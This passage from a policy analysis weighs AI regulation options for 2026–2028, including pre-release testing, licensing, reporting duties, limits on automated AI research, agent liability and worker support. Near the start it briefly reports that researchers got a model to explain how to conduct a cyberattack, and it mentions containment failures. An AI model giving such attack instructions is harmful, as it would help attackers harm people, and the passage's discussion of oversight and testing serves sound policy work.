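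Ten days later the government forced two models off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes a 12 June directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to explain how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

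The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic falls short. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for clearance to launch the model widely.

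Analysts with different politics concluded that this amounted to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary preapproval regime. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* agreed, and reported that the administration had finished the detailed framework in early August but refused to publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), by the same author, noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

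Testing before release makes the most sense if new models bring sudden dangers that defenders can prepare for. At the pace METR currently measures, time horizons grow by about 21% in 30 days, so a 30-day testing window gives defenders a modest head start. Hospitals and banks could use it to fix flaws before attackers get the same tool. The window helps less if AI research compounds, because a developer can use a model internally for months before the 30 days begin. It also helps less if comparable models are already widely available, as Kapoor and colleagues expect.

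A government that controls model releases can abuse that control. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a new model and denies it to the other. Licensing may also restrict speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) is unsure whether model weights count as speech but would build free-speech protections into any licensing regime.

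These objections are to secret, improvised control more than to testing. A statute could publish the criteria, set a deadline for each decision and let developers appeal to a court. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through this kind of process. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the basis for a workable system but criticizes it for not being mandatory. The president could not simply have made it mandatory. An analysis in Just Security argues that a permit requirement would need authority from an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new law from Congress.

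*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals now in Congress. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that a draft bill circulated by Anthropic is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and might even make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

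### What companies do before release

A reporting duty would require developers to tell a regulator when they start using a stronger model internally, how much of their research is done by AI agents, how fast their models are improving and what has gone wrong. California's SB 53 already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state and to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reporting nationwide, with powers to investigate and more visibility into internal deployment. Its US policy director said after this year's containment failures that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient".

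The AI Futures Project has the most reason to want such reports, since its forecast depends on what happens inside AI companies. Kapoor and colleagues also want early warning. METR's study of Anthropic showed that an outsider can estimate the pace of research, but METR needed the company's cooperation to do it.

Companies can reasonably fear that reports will expose their methods. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attack. A regulator can avoid most of this danger by asking for results rather than the methods behind them. For example, a company could report that capabilities are growing twice as fast as before without disclosing which training method is responsible.

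Reports may also arrive too late to matter. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence around November 2027, so a law that took effect in mid-2027 would produce one or two quarterly reports before then. People who take that date seriously therefore want limits as well as reports. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, could require companies to stay within limits on how fast capabilities grow and to maintain "meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

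California's SB 27, which a state senator introduced in December 2026, is more specific. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would impose two limits from April 2027. The largest developers could use only a set percentage of their computing power for frontier AI research, including the agents that help with it. They would also have to wait a set period after a model's weights last changed before using the model to automate that research, although they could sell it to customers in the meantime. The AI Futures Project has advised a co-sponsor, so its praise for the bill is not independent.

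If AI research is not about to compound, these limits would delay useful technology for little benefit, and developers outside California's reach could catch up. A legislature could reduce these drawbacks by writing the limits now but applying them only if company reports show a specified acceleration. The trigger would have to be based on numbers that developers cannot easily manipulate, which is another reason to start collecting them.

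### Rules for companies instead of models

Training-compute thresholds miss much of what agents gain from longer runs. Ball would instead regulate developers based on how much they spend on research and development. He told Wiblin that companies track this spending accurately because it is tax-deductible, and that they tend to overstate it. He would model oversight on bank supervision rather than drug approval, because a drug stays the same after it is approved, while AI products change constantly. A supervisor would examine how a company tests, secures and monitors its systems. It could also issue something like bank examiners' "matters requiring attention", which identify problems that management has to fix.

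SB 27 shows what such a rule might look like. It covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Counting only frontier AI research is sensible, since a carmaker may also spend billions on research. But it weakens Ball's argument from tax, because a company would have to decide for itself which chips and salaries count as frontier research, and one close to the $1 billion threshold would have a reason to classify them as something else.

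A spending threshold will also miss some capable developers. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, Beam's four weeks of reinforcement learning would have cost about $21 million. Reflection could therefore have trained Beam while spending far less than $1 billion in a year, even though the training may have used more than 10²⁵ operations. A small company can also build a capable model by imitating a larger one. To cover such developers, the law could let the regulator add any developer whose model passes a capability test.

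Ball's larger fear is that industries threatened by AI will capture a central regulator and use it to protect jobs. He prefers private inspection bodies that the government charters and audits. But a developer that chooses and pays its inspector can look for a lenient one. The Super Intelligence Force, a task force the White House unveiled in October, has already told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. A supervisor could guard against lenient audits by assigning the auditors itself or re-examining a random sample of their work.

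Supervising AI companies is the proposal that depends least on which forecast is right. It covers models used only inside the company, which matters if each advance in AI research speeds up the next, and it also covers routine security and monitoring for the agents that offices buy.

### Agents that act for other people

Suppose a factory's purchasing agent orders 10,000 pumps instead of 1,000 from a supplier's sales agent. The manager may have typed the wrong number, the model may have misread it, or the harness may have dropped a spending limit when it compacted the history. The fault lies in a different place in each case, and nobody can tell which case occurred without a record.

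An identity rule would make the agent state whom it acts for and how much it may commit them to. A record-keeping rule would make the factory keep a log of instructions, tool calls and approvals. These logs would need little storage, since the 200-turn run in the earlier cost example comes to about two megabytes of text. Privacy is a more serious concern because logs can contain medical or financial details. The law could leave each log with the business that runs the agent, require the business to release it only in a dispute, and set a date for deleting it.

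The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but this requirement has not yet taken effect. In the United States, courts would mostly have to apply ordinary contract and negligence law. Executive Order 14409 directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use agents to access data illegally, but it does not address accidents. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, and Representative Lori Trahan published a separate liability bill in October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Ball would limit developers' liability for what their customers do. These approaches conflict in a case like the pumps, where a vague instruction and a careless model may both be at fault.

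These rules matter most if Ball is right and agents soon handle a large share of office work. Liability would work well then because courts can respond to harms that no legislator foresaw. But it deters catastrophes poorly, because a company worth $50 billion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $500 billion of damage. Ball himself told Wiblin that markets, insurance and liability may not deal efficiently with very unlikely disasters, and that government is best placed to handle them. Liability for everyday errors therefore needs to be combined with testing and supervision.

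### Support for workers

In 2025 Ball knew of very few good proposals for handling labour market turmoil. He suspected that the people who would normally write them found the subject painful, because it meant imagining a machine that outdoes them at a skill they are proud of. He also saw a political danger in millions of young people training for office careers that no longer exist. Proposals remain scarce, but Senator Ruben Gallego's October 2026 plan calls for a "New Deal-style public service jobs program" for people who lose their jobs to AI.

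Subsidies for hiring young people would fit the evidence better, since employers have so far cut junior hiring more than existing jobs, but they are expensive for what they achieve. Suppose a subsidy of $10,000 per junior job completely reversed the 16% relative fall in young workers' employment found in the payroll study. Employers would have provided 84 of every 100 subsidised jobs anyway, so each of the 16 extra jobs would cost $62,500. Subsidising only the jobs that a firm adds would cost less, but would reward firms that were growing anyway.

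The evidence that AI caused the decline is also mixed, and a permanent programme might outlast the problem. A trigger would help here too. Congress could pass support for entry-level workers now but release the money only if payroll data showed young people's employment in exposed occupations falling past a set point. Some US unemployment benefits already have a trigger and last longer automatically when a state's unemployment is high.

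Such support would suit Ball's forecast. It would suit that of Kapoor and colleagues less well, because their slower transition gives schools and employers more time to adapt. If agents could do all white-collar work by 2028, helping people into office jobs would prepare them for work about to disappear, and they would need income from some other source. Ball has told Wiblin that he worries about this too, because the balance between labour and capital that made capitalism work for workers might collapse.

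### Stronger defences and better institutions

Much of Executive Order 14409 concerns cyber defence. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse to find and confirm software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also told the federal cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain defensive tools, including frontier models where appropriate. But the order relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. This gap is serious because AI already finds flaws much faster than volunteers and companies fix them.

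Some threats are definite enough to act on under any forecast. In 2025 Ball listed quantum-resistant encryption as one case where governments should act early. In the first week of December 2026 the NSA urged immediate upgrades to cryptographic standards after new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ball recommends several layers of imperfect defences against biological attacks. AI companies would watch for misuse, firms that make DNA would screen their orders and customers, monitoring systems would look for outbreaks, and manufacturers would be ready to produce vaccines. If three such layers each stopped 80% of attacks independently, only 0.8% would get past all three. The real figure would be higher, because someone skilled enough to evade one layer is more likely to evade the next.

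Institutional reform is slower, and Kapoor and colleagues think it has been neglected. For instance, they object to bans on legal advice from AI because they think the bans protect existing arrangements. Other obstacles are administrative. Ball says that US agencies that have cut staff cannot move the unspent salaries into the technology budgets that pay for AI. Public-records laws may also make officials' chatbot questions public, so young staff use their personal accounts.

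Defences such as patched hospital networks remain worth having against weaker models, which far more people will have access to than the most capable system. People who expect superintelligence soon object that these defences won't stop a system smarter than its defenders, and they may be right about the most capable one. However, many reforms would take longer than the AI Futures Project's forecast allows.

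### Rules that begin in 2027 and 2028

The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems show how far rules can lag behind the technology. They apply to uses such as screening job applicants, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

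Starting from December 2026, that is a wait of 12 or 20 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by

$$2^{12/3.6}\approx 10\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2^{20/3.6}\approx 47$$

The table applies these multiples to METR's 27 hours and adds two more modest projections. The last row starts from the rough October estimate for OpenAI's own research tasks.

| Projection | Latest estimate | December 2027 | August 2028 |
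|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tasks, doubling every 3.6 months | 27 hours | 272 hours | 1,270 hours |
| METR's tasks, doubling every 7 months | 27 hours | 89 hours | 196 hours |
| OpenAI's research tasks, doubling every 5 months | 2¼ hours | 16 hours | 48 hours |

By August 2028, agents would complete tasks that take a person more than seven months of full-time work under the first projection, but only about six days under the last. Any of the three projections could be wrong. The 3.6-month rate is based on a short period and on checkable tasks, mostly in software. Shortages of chips or power could slow it, as could limits like those in SB 27, and compounding research could speed it up. METR may also be unable to measure horizons of several months, because it would need people to attempt tasks that long.

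The duties the EU imposes depend on what a system is used for, so improvements in agents will not by themselves make the duties irrelevant. But one of these duties is human oversight, which gets harder as tasks get longer. A recruiter can check an agent's shortlist of ten applicants, but not a month-long run in which the agent wrote the advertisement, interviewed hundreds of people and revised its own criteria.

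A legislature that cannot predict the technology should put the goal in the statute and leave the details to a regulator that can revise them. The law might require that a person can stop an agent and reconstruct what it did, while the regulator decides every six months which tests show compliance. At the current rate, horizons could still triple between reviews. Ordinary US rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft and answers public comments, often takes longer than six months, so Congress would have to authorise a faster procedure for technical updates. A regulator that can tighten rules quickly can also loosen them quickly or use them against a disfavoured company, so published reasons and appeals matter as much here as in licensing.

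### Comparing the policies

The ratings below are rough judgements of how each policy would fare if one forecast were right.

| Policy | Agents spread by checkability | AI research compounds | Institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing before release | Useful | Essential, if it covers internal use | Useful |
| Approval for every release | Misdirected | Useful | Misdirected |
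| Reports on internal use and research automation | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Limits on automated AI research | Misdirected | Essential | Misdirected |
| Supervision of companies | Useful | Essential | Useful |
| Identity, records and liability for agents | Essential | Useful | Essential |
| Support for entry-level workers | Essential | Misdirected | Useful |
| Stronger defences and institutional reform | Useful | Useful | Essential |

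Five of the eight policies are worth having under all three forecasts: testing, reports, supervision, rules for agents, and stronger defences. Reports, agent records and software repairs are the natural place to start because they cost little and don't require anyone to settle the argument about superintelligence first. Testing is also a good place to start once its criteria are public. Support for entry-level workers could be worth having under all three forecasts if it took effect only when a trigger was met, since it would then cost almost nothing if it wasn't needed.

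People disagree most about limits on automated research. The case for these limits depends on how likely the gains from that research are to compound, so better evidence on compounding would change more minds about this policy than about any other.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. The day after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that they could end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives. He predicted that a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing would pass in the first few months of 2027.

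With 56 senators, Democrats need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. If the president vetoes the bill, they need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to reach the two thirds of each house required to override him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the threat of a veto to favour light regulation. Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, partly because AI companies are softening their opposition. There is some evidence for this view, since the administration already controls releases and has now demanded external audits.

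Testing and a legal power to block models therefore seem most likely, because the administration already practises both and all three bills include them. A large jobs programme seems less likely because it would be expensive and has attracted less attention. Limits on the pace of research have one Republican backer so far, Representative Celeste Maloy, who joined Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of their bill would take effect 18 months after it became law. At METR's current rate, time horizons would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. However, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

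State law is the other open question. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state rules, though the original FRONTIER Act would have. Some opponents of regulation insist on an override, so Democrats may have to accept one to win Republican votes. Congressional committees can hold hearings and subpoena the unpublished framework without the president's signature. California does not need his signature either, but SB 27's limits could normally begin in April only if two thirds of each chamber voted for the bill as an urgent measure.
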